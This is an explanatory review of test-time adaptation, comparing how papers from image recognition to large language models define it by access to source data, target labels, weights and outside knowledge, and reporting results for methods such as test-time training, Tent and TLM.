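# Test-time adaptation of language models to distribution shift: competing definitions and their access assumptions

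## What is test-time adaptation, and what do its definitions disagree about?

Test-time adaptation is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model, or the system around it, while the model is in use, so that it handles data unlike its training data. The idea developed in image recognition, where a model trained on clean photographs may be given ones taken in bad weather or with a cheaper camera. Researchers now apply it to large language models as well, but they disagree on what the term covers. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adjusting a model's parameters "using only unlabeled test data". In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the term means changing a language model's behaviour "without updating model parameters", which the paper does by filling the prompt with examples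 of the task and their correct answers.

The two definitions conflict over whether a method changes the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers set by training. They also conflict over worked examples, because an example with its answer attached is labeled, and one definition allows only unlabeled data. A report that test-time adaptation raised a model's accuracy by five points therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used. Without that, the reader can't tell whether someone had to label data first, or whether the method would work on a model that its user can only reach over the internet.

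### A retailer's model at a bank

Suppose a software company trains a model to sort customers' messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants. Its training data are messages to online retailers, each filed by a person under one of five headings: payments, deliveries, account access, cancellations and complaints. A bank buys the model and keeps the five headings, but the model misfiles more messages than it did for the retailers. The bank has 2,000 unfiled messages from its own customers, and it may also have 32 that a member of staff has filed by hand.

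The correct heading for a message is its label. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, which here means how often each pairing of a message and its correct heading occurs. The source domain is the distribution the model was trained on, here that of the retailers' messages, and the target domain is the different distribution it is used on, here that of the bank's messages. A target label is the correct heading for a bank message.

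The base model is the trained model before any adaptation. (Upasani and colleagues use the term in another common sense, for a model that has not been trained to follow instructions.) The adaptation procedure is whatever then changes the model, its input or its output during use. At the bank, that could be a program that processes the 2,000 messages and slightly adjusts the weights, or one that pastes the 32 filed messages in front of every new message.

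### Three ways the data can change

The joint distribution of messages $x$ and headings $y$ can be factored in two ways. One is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each message occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that each heading is right for a given message. The other is $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, where $p(y)$ is how common each heading is and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of messages under a given heading. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

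Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. The bank's customers write about overdrafts and direct debits, which retailers' customers seldom mention, but any given message would go under the same heading in both places. Most work on test-time adaptation assumes this kind of shift.

Label shift means that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Perhaps half of the retailers' messages were about deliveries, compared with one in twenty at the bank, which posts only cards and letters. The delivery messages themselves read much as they did before.

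Conditional shift changes $p(y \mid x)$, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, a retailer would file the customer message "I want to cancel my order" under cancellations, but a bank would file it under payments, because there "order" means a standing order (a regular payment out of an account) rather than a purchase.

This last kind of shift has no settled name. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls it concept shift and gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, call it a Y|X-shift. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, also use "concept shift", but only when the input distribution stays the same. They use "conditional shift" for a change in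 $p(x \mid y)$ while the headings stay as common as before. For example, customers who are locked out of their accounts might describe the problem in new words. The formulas are therefore a safer guide than the names when comparing these papers.

The three kinds of shift can overlap, and the bank would probably face all of them at once. Niu and colleagues note that real shifts often combine covariate and label shift. A single change can even be both. If the wording of a message fully determines its heading, a fall in the share of delivery messages changes both the mix of inputs and how common each heading is, while every message keeps its old heading. The textbook chapter calls this case degenerate.

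Much of the disagreement over labels comes from which shift a researcher expects. The standard textbook correction for covariate shift gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target data, which requires target inputs but no target labels. Conditional shift is harder to correct without target labels, because it changes how labels depend on inputs. Zeng and colleagues study tables of facts about people in different US states, predicting, for instance, whether someone earns over $50,000. They argue that the relation between inputs and labels often differs between states because the tables leave out variables that matter, and that the source data may then offer little insight into the target. They are therefore willing to use 32 labelled examples from the target state, and they still call their method test-time adaptation.

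### Which labels are in dispute

The query is the target item that the system is currently answering and will be scored on. Its label stays hidden under every definition, including the permissive ones. When Upasani and colleagues choose worked examples for a prompt, they exclude the query and anything with the same text. Papers disagree about whether the labels of other target items must also stay hidden.

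The the phrase "the method uses no test labels" is therefore ambiguous. It might mean that when message 501 reaches the bank, nobody has told the system where that message belongs, or that nobody has told it where any bank message belongs. *COLA* (2025), which describes a method for adapting models that match images to text, takes the second, stricter reading, under which target labels exist "exclusively for evaluation purposes". A prompt full of worked examples from the bank satisfies only the looser reading.

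An input also stops being the query once its label is revealed. The textbook chapter describes online learning as a cycle in which a system receives an input, commits to a prediction, and only then learns the true answer. Suppose a clerk at the bank moves a misfiled message to the right heading at 10:05. The message's label was hidden when the system was scored on it, but the message can now be used as a labelled example for the one that arrives at 10:06.

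Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) build their whole protocol on this ordering in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. Their agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Each agent works through a stream of related tasks, such as repairs to one codebase. It makes sixteen parallel attempts at each new task, and the researchers score them before anything from them enters the agent's context or weights. The agent may learn from the attempts, and from feedback from its environment such as how many tests a repair passed, only after this scoring.

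That feedback falls between a label and no label. If the system files a message under deliveries and is told only that this is wrong, four headings remain possible, whereas a label would identify the correct one. Mirtaheri and colleagues allow outcome feedback but not demonstrations (worked examples with their answers) or help from a stronger model. They also require that what the agent has learned persists from task to task. Their definition would therefore exclude the many-shot prompts of Upasani and colleagues. It would also exclude a label-free method that adapts to each message separately and then resets, which Liang and colleagues count as a standard case.

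Methods also differ in how they use the inputs of queries, as distinct from their labels. *TTHE* (2026) adapts a harness, the program that manages a language model's calls and its interactions with its environment. The procedure adapts the harness on a batch of unlabelled tasks and is then scored on the same batch, so the queries help shape the system that answers them. It never has access to correct answers, reference solutions or hidden test results, and it passes no scores to later batches. Compared with the agents of Mirtaheri and colleagues, the method uses more information from the query before answering and less from the evaluation afterwards. Neither has access to the query's label before scoring.

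### Labels and weights are separate disputes

Test-time adaptation methods may or may not use target labels, and may or may not change weights. All four combinations occur, not only the two in the opening statements. Hu and colleagues change weights without using target labels, while Upasani and colleagues use labels without changing weights. Zeng and colleagues use labels and change weights, but only those of a small network that takes a language model's output as input, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

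*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the remaining combination, adaptation without labels or changes to the weights. The model answers several rewordings of each question. The system then compares the answers that seem better with those that seem worse, and stores short written rules to include in the prompts for later questions.

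The case for requiring weight changes looks weak, even among those who insist on unlabelled data. Liang and colleagues allow a method to alter either the model or its input, and Xiao and Snoek add the prompt. An experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues gives some support to these broader definitions. On 109 agent tasks, keeping past attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. A definition limited to weight changes would have excluded most of that gain. Whether to allow labels is harder to settle, because labels take time to obtain and carry information that inputs may lack.

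### Six questions about access

Names don't reliably distinguish these settings. Hu and colleagues present their method as "test-time learning", distinct from test-time adaptation. Yet their comparison of settings gives the two identical entries for outside knowledge, source data, target data and losses, and the only difference is that one is described as "unsupervised" and the other as "self-supervised". Niu and colleagues use "test-time learning" for a broad category that includes test-time adaptation. A method's access assumptions, meaning what the adaptation procedure may see and change, are a more useful guide. Six questions cover most of these assumptions.

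1. Does the procedure see source data? Some methods keep the labelled source data at hand throughout deployment, others need only unlabelled source inputs or statistics computed from them, and others do without. For the bank, the question is whether the software company will hand over the retailers' messages, which their customers' privacy may well forbid.

2. How many target inputs does it see, and when? Liang and colleagues distinguish adapting to one small batch in isolation, adapting to a stream in which each batch appears once, and collecting the whole target set for repeated passes. They count all three as test-time adaptation. Xiao and Snoek treat adaptation to the entire target set before prediction as a neighbouring problem, so a program that makes ten overnight passes over the bank's 2,000 messages would be adaptation in one survey and something else in the other.

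3. Which target labels does it see? The answer may be none, or those of items already scored, or a set in hand from the start, like the bank's 32. Labels can also come in by a side door, when researchers use them to choose a method's settings. Zeng and colleagues do this, and say so, even for the models that they do not adapt.

4. Can it change the weights, compute gradients or read output probabilities? A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error, and computing one takes memory as well as permission: for one image model, Niu and colleagues cite 5,165 megabytes for a gradient-based method against 832 for ordinary use. Leaving the weights alone does not mean that text is all a method needs. Zheng and colleagues aim at models that users reach only as black boxes, but their system ranks answers by how probable the model finds them, so the service has to give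 out those probabilities.

5. Does it require changes to the original training? Some methods add an extra learning task at that stage, to have something to practise on later without labels. The bank could use one only if the software company had planned for it before the sale. Other methods take any finished model as it comes.

6. Does it draw on outside knowledge? This might be a searchable collection of documents, a tool, or a stronger model. For the bank it could be a glossary of banking terms. *TTHE* lets its procedure run whatever public tests a task provides, which gives a partial check on the answer to the query itself. Even the list of headings is knowledge of a sort: *COLA*, for all its strictness about labels, generally assumes that the set of possible categories is known in advance.

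## What did the first definitions allow a method to see?

Researchers wrote the early definitions of test-time adaptation for image classifiers, mostly between 2020 and 2023. The terms that language-model papers now dispute come from that field. Liang and colleagues trace the phrase "test-time adaptation" to a 1998 paper on speech recognition, which adapted a model built for speakers in general to one new speaker, using unlabelled data.

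None of the early definitions let a method learn from target labels. They differed on whether a method could alter the original training and how much target data it could collect before it had to make predictions.

### Test-time training: practising on the query

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, observed that even a single unlabelled image gives a hint about the distribution it came from. To use that hint, they trained the model on a self-supervised task, meaning one whose correct answers a program can generate from the input alone. The program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model predicts the angle.

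The method begins before deployment. The network has a stack of shared layers, with weights $\theta_e$, which then splits into two branches. One branch, with weights $\theta_m$, names the object in the image, and the other, with weights $\theta_s$, predicts the rotation. Training on the labelled source images minimises the sum of both losses (a loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are):

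$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\Big]$$

When a test image $x$ arrives, the program makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and takes ten small gradient steps on the shared weights $\theta_e$ to reduce the rotation loss $l_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$. The object branch, whose own weights stay fixed, then classifies the image using the updated shared layers. The standard version discards the update afterwards, so every image starts from the same trained model. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated weights for the next image. Neither version uses the true label.

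It isn't obvious that practice at rotations should help a model to recognise dogs. A small step of size $\eta$ on the rotation loss changes the recognition loss by roughly

$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle,$$

so it helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth, convex losses. They then measured it on their actual networks, which are not convex, and found that over 75 corrupted test sets the inner product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from the standard method. Unfortunately nobody can check the condition in use, because computing $\nabla l_m$ takes the true label. It can also fail for mundane reasons. On video frames of aeroplanes the method gained nothing over joint training alone, and when the researchers looked at the frames they found black margins on two sides, which gave the rotation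 away. An aeroplane in an empty sky is also hard for a person to orient.

Sun and colleagues tested mainly on CIFAR-10-C, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, corrupted in fifteen ways such as noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, their figures average 34.6% error across the fifteen corruptions for an ordinary network and 33.3% for one trained on both tasks but not updated at test time. Test-time training reduced the error to 31.0% in the standard version and 20.4% in the online one. Most of the online version's gain therefore came from what the model had learned from earlier target images, and little came from training on the query itself. That gain depends on the images having similar shifts. All the images in each test had the same kind of corruption, in shuffled order, and they say the online version suits a shift that stays constant or changes smoothly.

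### Tent: adapting a finished model

Test-time training is of no use to somebody who already has a trained model without a rotation branch. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, addressed this case and named it fully test-time adaptation, in which "the model has only the test data and its own parameters". Their method, Tent, reduces the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how undecided they are. For a prediction $\hat y$ that gives probability $p(\hat y_c)$ to each class $c$, the entropy is

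$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c).$$

Suppose a model assigns a blurred photograph probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.2 for horse. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.61. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so the entropy falls by the same amount even if the animal is a cat and the update has made the prediction worse.

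The argument for the objective is empirical. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues showed that, on corrupted images, more confident predictions were more often correct and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. Making the model more confident might therefore undo some of the damage from corruption.

Minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, because the update can raise the probability of "dog" from 0.5 to 1, which brings the entropy to zero without changing the answer. Tent avoids this by adjusting one set of parameters for a whole batch of images, 128 at a time for CIFAR-10-C. An adjustment that makes one prediction more confident may make another less confident, so the easiest way to lower the average entropy may be a change that suits the target domain generally.

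A batch is not a complete safeguard, because the model can also reach zero entropy by calling every image a dog. Liang and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to maximise

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\hat y_i),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the batch's $n$ predictions. If every image is a certain dog, both terms are zero. If half are certain dogs and half certain cats, the first term rises to 0.69 and the second stays at zero, so the objective prefers the varied answer. The remedy carries an assumption of its own, since it pulls the predictions towards equal numbers in each class. For the bank, where one message in twenty is about a delivery, that pull would be wrong, and some later methods replace the equal split with an estimate of the real one.

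Tent changes very little of the network. Many image models contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $x$ that the network computes. They subtract a mean $\mu$ and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Tent discards the means and standard deviations from the source data and estimates new ones from each target batch. It then updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, by gradient descent to lower entropy. It keeps the other parameters fixed because, without source data, the weights are the only record of what the model learned, and a careless update can destroy it. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues updated all the parameters, the result never beat the unadapted model.

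Tent also differs from test-time training in the order of its steps. By default, it predicts before taking its gradient step, so the step affects predictions only from the next batch onward. A query's own batch affects its answer only through the new means and standard deviations.

### Four settings in one table

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues set out their definition by comparing it with three existing practices. The table below gives their comparison in words instead of symbols.

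| Setting | Source data | Target data | Loss in training | Loss in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | inputs with labels | error on labelled target items | none |
| Domain adaptation | inputs with labels | inputs only | error on labelled source items, plus a cross-domain loss | none |
| Test-time training | inputs with labels | inputs only | error on labelled source items, plus a self-supervised loss on source inputs | the same self-supervised loss, on target inputs |
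| Fully test-time adaptation | none | inputs only | none | a label-free loss on target inputs |

Fine-tuning is the only method in the table that uses target labels. It continues ordinary training on labelled examples from the new domain, as the bank could do with its 32 filed messages, and ends before the model is put into use.

Domain adaptation does not require target labels, but it requires data from both domains at once. The cross-domain loss is typically lower when the network represents source and target inputs similarly. So either the bank would need the retailers' messages, or the software company would need the bank's.

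Test-time training uses a self-supervised loss from the rotation task, on source images before deployment and on target images in use. Fully test-time adaptation keeps only a loss on target images in use. The "none" under training loss means that the definition sets no requirements for how the model was trained. The model must still output probabilities and allow gradients, and for Tent it also needs suitable normalisation layers.

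The source-data column combines access to source data before deployment with access during it, and the difference matters in practice. Niu and colleagues separate methods that keep labelled source data during deployment from those, like test-time training, that use it beforehand and need not retain it. They reserve "source-free" for methods that adapt an off-the-shelf model without retaining source samples. Test-time training is also source-free in the looser sense that no source data is present during the update. A hospital worried about patients' records would care whether the data is absent, while a customer with a finished model would care whether the method required special training.

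### What the narrower access achieved

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues report an error of 40.8% for the unadapted model, 17.5% for test-time training and 14.3% for Tent. Two domain-adaptation methods that trained on source and target data together reached 18.3% and 16.7%. Tent had the lowest error even though its definition of adaptation allowed the least access.

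In the same experiment, re-estimating the normalisation means and standard deviations, without using entropy or gradients, cut the error to 17.3%. This was slightly better than test-time training and accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points by which Tent reduced the error. The comparison was also offline, so the methods could adapt to the target set before predicting. The figures are therefore not comparable with those reported by Sun and colleagues, who used a different type of normalisation and processed images one at a time or in a single stream.

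Offline access also helped Tent on other datasets. On ImageNet-C, a larger set of corrupted photographs with 1,000 classes, its error was 44.0% online and 42.3% offline. For a model trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and used on handwritten digits (MNIST), Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 12.5% after one online pass, 10.0% after one offline pass, and 6.5% after a hundred passes.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tested whether Tent was only fitting the model to the images it would be scored on. They adapted the model on a separate set of target images and scored it on the usual ones. When the two sets were the same size, the error differed by less than 0.1 points from adapting on the scored images themselves, so what Tent learns seems to apply to the domain rather than to particular images.

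Tent did harm in the other direction between the two digit sets. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%, while random guessing would give 90%. A likely explanation is that lowering entropy helps only while the model's confident answers are mostly right. At 71.3% error they probably were not, and each update made the model surer of its mistakes. A domain-adaptation method that also used the labelled handwritten digits reached 38.7%, so the forbidden source data would have helped a great deal here. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues say that success on this shift required training on source and target together.

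Tent also brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new photographs gathered by the same procedure as the originals, with no visible shift. Test-time training lowered the error there slightly, from 16.7% to 15.9%. The two methods have different weaknesses, and their ranking on corrupted images doesn't settle which definition is more useful.

### How the surveys widened and narrowed the term

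After both methods became known, people began to use their names loosely. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and Jia (2022) complained of "severe confusion" and of comparisons between methods that worked under different rules. They proposed classifying protocols by whether the method changes the loss used in source training and whether it makes one pass over the target data or several. They define one pass to mean that no later input may affect the prediction for an earlier one.

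They preferred the strict answer to both questions, an unmodified training loss and a single pass. They allowed more source information than Tent's definition does. Their method uses the average and spread of the source features in each class, which they compute in advance. They argued that such summaries are small and reveal nothing private. The method also keeps a queue of recent target images and goes over them repeatedly after making its predictions. This follows their rule about later inputs but would break a rule that a method may process each image only once.

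Su, Xu and Jia also say that the original test-time training fits better with source-free domain adaptation, in which a method collects the whole target set and trains on it for many rounds. That seems wrong for the algorithm as Sun and colleagues described it, because their online version handles each image as it arrives, without using later ones. It does fail the other condition, since it needs a special loss in source training.

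Liang and colleagues instead widened the term to cover adaptation to single batches, streams and whole target sets. They call the last of these test-time domain adaptation, their name for source-free domain adaptation. The formal definitions of all three specify unlabelled target data, although the survey also lists variants in which people label a few target items. Test-time training falls under two branches. The standard version, which resets the model after each image, is single-batch adaptation with a batch of one. The version that keeps its updates is online adaptation, the branch for streams, which also includes Tent.

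Test-time training falls outside Tent's definition but inside a broader one, although there is no disagreement about how it works. During use, test-time training and Tent both have access to only a model and unlabelled target inputs. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues exclude test-time training because it requires adding a second task to the training before deployment. Liang and colleagues define adaptation by what happens after the model is trained, so the added task does not disqualify a method. They treat it as a secondary distinction, between methods that need a "customized" source model and those that work on any model "on-the-fly".

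Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) narrowed the term again in their survey of online methods, *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*. Under their definition, a model may process the test data only once and must predict promptly. Before adaptation it must have its original architecture, with no layers modified and no branches added during training, though a method may still add layers or prompts once the model is in use. They leave out methods that need any customisation at the source stage, partly because these are hard to compare on equal terms, and they treat test-time training and offline adaptation as separate, related tasks.

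Tent passes this test as an algorithm, but its 14.3% result does not, because that figure came from offline adaptation. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for one pass and for ten, with accuracies of 79.8% and 81.7%. They classified the first run as online adaptation and the second as test-time domain adaptation, although both used the same algorithm.

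The difference between one pass and many can be larger than that. On Office-Home, whose images range from clip art to photographs of real objects, Yu and colleagues found an average accuracy of 59.8% without adaptation, 63.8% with the best online method and 69.6% with the best offline one. Re-estimating normalisation statistics, which had added more than 22 points on CIFAR-10-C, slightly lowered accuracy on Office-Home. Much of the early optimism about adapting with so little access was based on results with artificial corruptions, which carried over poorly to differences between kinds of image.

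The line between training and testing is even less clear for source-free domain adaptation. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) adds a row for this setting to Tent's table. As in fully test-time adaptation, the model is pretrained on labelled source data, then adapted on unlabelled target inputs with the same kind of loss. The only difference is that the table lists this loss under training instead of testing. An overnight run over the bank's messages could therefore count as either, depending on when the bank considers the model to be in use.

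The term "source-free" also does not specify what a method may do with the model. *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Fang, Yap and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into white-box methods, which have the model's parameters, and black-box methods, which can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Neither kind has source data or target labels. Tent works only in the white-box case because it must compute gradients and change parameters, so it could not adapt the retailers' model if the software company offered that model only as an online service.

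The surveys also differ over when a method should discard its updates. Wang, Luo and colleagues' formal definition returns the model to its original state after each target domain, whereas continual adaptation keeps the updates from one domain to the next. In Yu and colleagues' tests, keeping the updates across the fifteen corruptions lowered Tent's accuracy from 43.8% to 37.1% on ImageNet-C but raised it from 79.8% to 80.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Resetting at the right moment requires an external signal that the domain has changed, and Tent's table of settings has no column for this information about the target data.

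## How is adaptation defined for language models when no labels are given?

An unlabelled photograph gives an image classifier no obvious training target, so the early methods had to supply a rotation task or reduce the entropy of the predictions. Developers train a language model, by contrast, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so the tokens of an unlabelled prompt can themselves serve as targets. At the bank, a program could have the model predict the sixth word of a customer's message from the first five, compare the prediction with the actual word and adjust the weights before anyone has filed the message.

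*Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) describes test-time adaptation as updating a deployed model "(or its inputs) using only unlabeled test data". Hu and colleagues define it as choosing some of the model's parameters $\Theta$ and minimising an unsupervised loss $\mathcal{L}(x;\Theta)$ over target inputs $x$. Neither definition specifies how many target inputs the method may learn from before it answers, or whether it may consult other text, and the methods below differ widely on both.

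The idea is older than large language models. In dynamic evaluation, a language model predicts a stretch of a document, is scored on its prediction, updates its weights on that stretch and moves on to the next. The label at each position is the next token, which is available once the model has made its prediction. Krause and colleagues applied this method to transformers in 2019, and Rannen-Triki and colleagues returned to it in 2024.

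That arrangement doesn't work for question answering, because a prompt contains the question but not the correct answer. Early work had smaller models learn from their own answers instead. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, including a 2022 method in which one copy of a model learns from another copy's predictions and a 2023 method that generates answers and filters out the doubtful ones.

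### What counts as a shift when nobody knows the source?

Every definition of test-time adaptation assumes that the target domain differs from the source domain. Researchers can easily create such a difference for an image classifier, because they know the training set and can blur the test photographs. The source domain of a model such as Llama or Qwen is a huge body of text that its developers have not published. Hu and colleagues write the training distribution as $P(x)$ and the target distribution as $Q(x)\neq P(x)$, but they cannot measure the difference. Their notation also covers only inputs, so it does not specify whether the correct answers change.

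Hu and colleagues argue from differences in subject matter and users that a shift exists. Specialised fields such as medicine have terms and structures that may be rare in a general model's training data, and users differ in what they want and how they phrase it, including in dialect and slang. They built their benchmark, AdaptEval, from ten datasets on the premise that different tasks and domains have different distributions. Some of the data fit that premise poorly. Their sample item from the "Finance" dataset asks for a Halloween outfit, and ChatGPT generated the "Medicine" dialogues. The mathematics set GSM8K has a public training portion, which they pooled with the test questions, and the models may well have trained on it. A gain on AdaptEval is evidence that a method helps with those questions, but weaker evidence that it overcame a shift.

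Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *You only need 4 extra tokens* that, under a shift, the model has trouble predicting the input and is uncertain how to begin its answer. Their example is a Scottish customer who asks for "messages and a piece", meaning groceries and a sandwich. Anyone can measure these signs without source data, but they are ambiguous. A badly typed message is hard to predict in any domain, while "I want to cancel my order" is easy to predict even though it belongs under a different heading at the bank.

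Liu and colleagues can define the shift more precisely because they use a small model, XLM-RoBERTa, that developers tuned on a known dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the target questions contain speech-recognition or typing errors, some are in Arabic, Chinese or Spanish, and some come from other reading-comprehension datasets.

Another justification for adaptation does not assume a distribution shift. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, point out that training finds one set of weights that does well on average, which may not be the best set for any particular prompt. An update could therefore help even when the target and source domains match overall. If they are right, a higher score after adaptation does not by itself show that there was a shift.

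### Why learning the question might help with the answer

The method of Hu and colleagues, TLM, trains the model to predict its own prompts. The quantity it lowers is perplexity, which for a prompt of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{P}(x;\Theta)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1};\Theta)\Big).$$

Suppose a message has four tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, each given the tokens before it. The perplexity is about 8, the same as if every token had been one of eight equally likely options. If an update makes the word "overdraft" more probable and so raises the last probability to 0.08, the perplexity falls to about 5.6.

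What the bank wants is a better answer $y$, and nothing in the formula mentions $y$. Hu and colleagues connect the two with a first-order approximation. Let $q$ be the gradient of the prompt's log-probability, and $a$ the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability given the prompt. A small step of size $\eta$ on the prompt moves the parameters from $\Theta$ to $\Theta+\eta q$, which changes the log-probability of the correct answer by approximately

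$$\eta\,\langle q,a\rangle.$$

If the inner product is positive, a small enough step makes the correct answer more probable. Test-time training needed the same condition for rotations, with the rotated image in place of the prompt. Hu and colleagues assume the condition holds when the question and answer are closely related in meaning, on the grounds that the same parameters produce both.

They also computed the inner product of the two gradients on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs from AdaptEval's four specialised domains. It was non-negative in 98.75% of the batches and averaged +5.60. This supports the assumption well on average, but the measurement needed the correct answers, so someone who only has prompts can't repeat it. Averaging over 50 pairs may also hide individual questions for which the gradients conflict, and a result for one small step doesn't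 guarantee the same result for later steps.

Xu, Chen and Yin express the same difficulty through the identity $P(y\mid x)=P(x,y)/P(x)$. An update that makes the prompt more probable raises the probability of the answer given that prompt only if the probability of the two together rises by a larger factor. If the prompt becomes three times as probable, the prompt followed by its correct answer has to become more than three times as probable. Shared vocabulary and subject matter make this plausible, but minimizing the loss does not guarantee it.

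### Choosing prompts and limiting the update

TLM doesn't treat all prompts alike. Hu and colleagues found that training on high-perplexity prompts helped more, and that training on very easy ones could do harm, perhaps because the model had little left to learn from them. They multiply each prompt's loss by a weight

$$S(x)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,\mathcal{P}(x;\Theta)/\mathcal{P}_0 & \text{if }\mathcal{P}(x;\Theta)>\mathcal{P}_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

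with $\lambda=0.10$ and $\mathcal{P}_0=e^3\approx 20$. The four-token message above would count for nothing, a prompt with a perplexity of 40 would have a weight of about 0.2, and one of 80 would have twice that. They settled on $e^3$ by comparing scores on the evaluation datasets, which took correct answers.

The weighting makes little difference. For Llama-3-8B on the geography questions, plain perplexity minimisation raised the score from 24.50 to 31.90, and adding the weights raised it to 32.12. The weighting reduced gradient computations by 4.6% across the four domains.

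To avoid damaging what the model already knows, TLM uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank of 8 that Hu and colleagues use, the correction has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the correction initially leaves the model unchanged. When Hu and colleagues adapted a model to the specialised domains and then tested it on school mathematics, LoRA preserved its ability better than updating all the weights did.

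### What TLM achieved, and when it answered

Hu and colleagues score answers on most of AdaptEval with ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, multiplied by 100. It includes Tent, the entropy method from image recognition, for comparison. They adapted Tent to minimise the entropy of 80 tokens that the model generates.

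| Setting | Geography | Agriculture | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.50 | 8.34 | 12.65 | 23.29 |
| Tent, offline | 7.78 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 3.72 |
| TLM, offline | 32.12 | 13.19 | 23.72 | 32.42 |
| Tent, online | 8.04 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 4.89 |
| TLM, online | 27.87 | 15.79 | 13.40 | 24.55 |

Entropy minimisation ruined the model here. One likely reason is that a language model's output feeds back into its input. A model that keeps repeating a word is very sure of the next one, so repetition lowers entropy. Xu, Yao and colleagues name repetition and collapse as known risks of the approach. But entropy minimisation doesn't always fail. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, Hu and colleagues report 83.8% without adaptation, 84.2% for TLM, 84.6% for the entropy method Tent, and 85.6% for COME, a more cautious entropy method.

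Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 20% in the specialised domains, but their figures show only about 16% in two of sixteen cases. A more serious problem is that ROUGE gives higher scores to answers that sound like the reference. On the agriculture questions, TLM raised Llama-3-8B's ROUGE score by more than half, while BERTScore, which compares texts through a neural network's representation of their meaning, fell slightly, from 66.7 to 65.3. Both measures rose in most of the other comparisons, so style probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

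The offline and online rows differ in what the model has trained on before it answers. In the algorithm Hu and colleagues describe, the model answers each batch and then updates on it. Their main results, however, come from offline experiments, in which the model updates on all 5,000 test questions before it is tested on any of them. The method still counts as label-free because the model never sees a correct answer, but it couldn't be used for customers who expect a reply when they write.

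The online version achieved less than half of the offline gain in geography, about a seventh in finance and almost none in medicine. In agriculture it did better than the offline version. These differences can't be attributed to online adaptation alone, because the online runs also updated only once per hundred questions, at most 50 times in all, whereas the offline runs used batches of one.

### Other ways to adapt without labels

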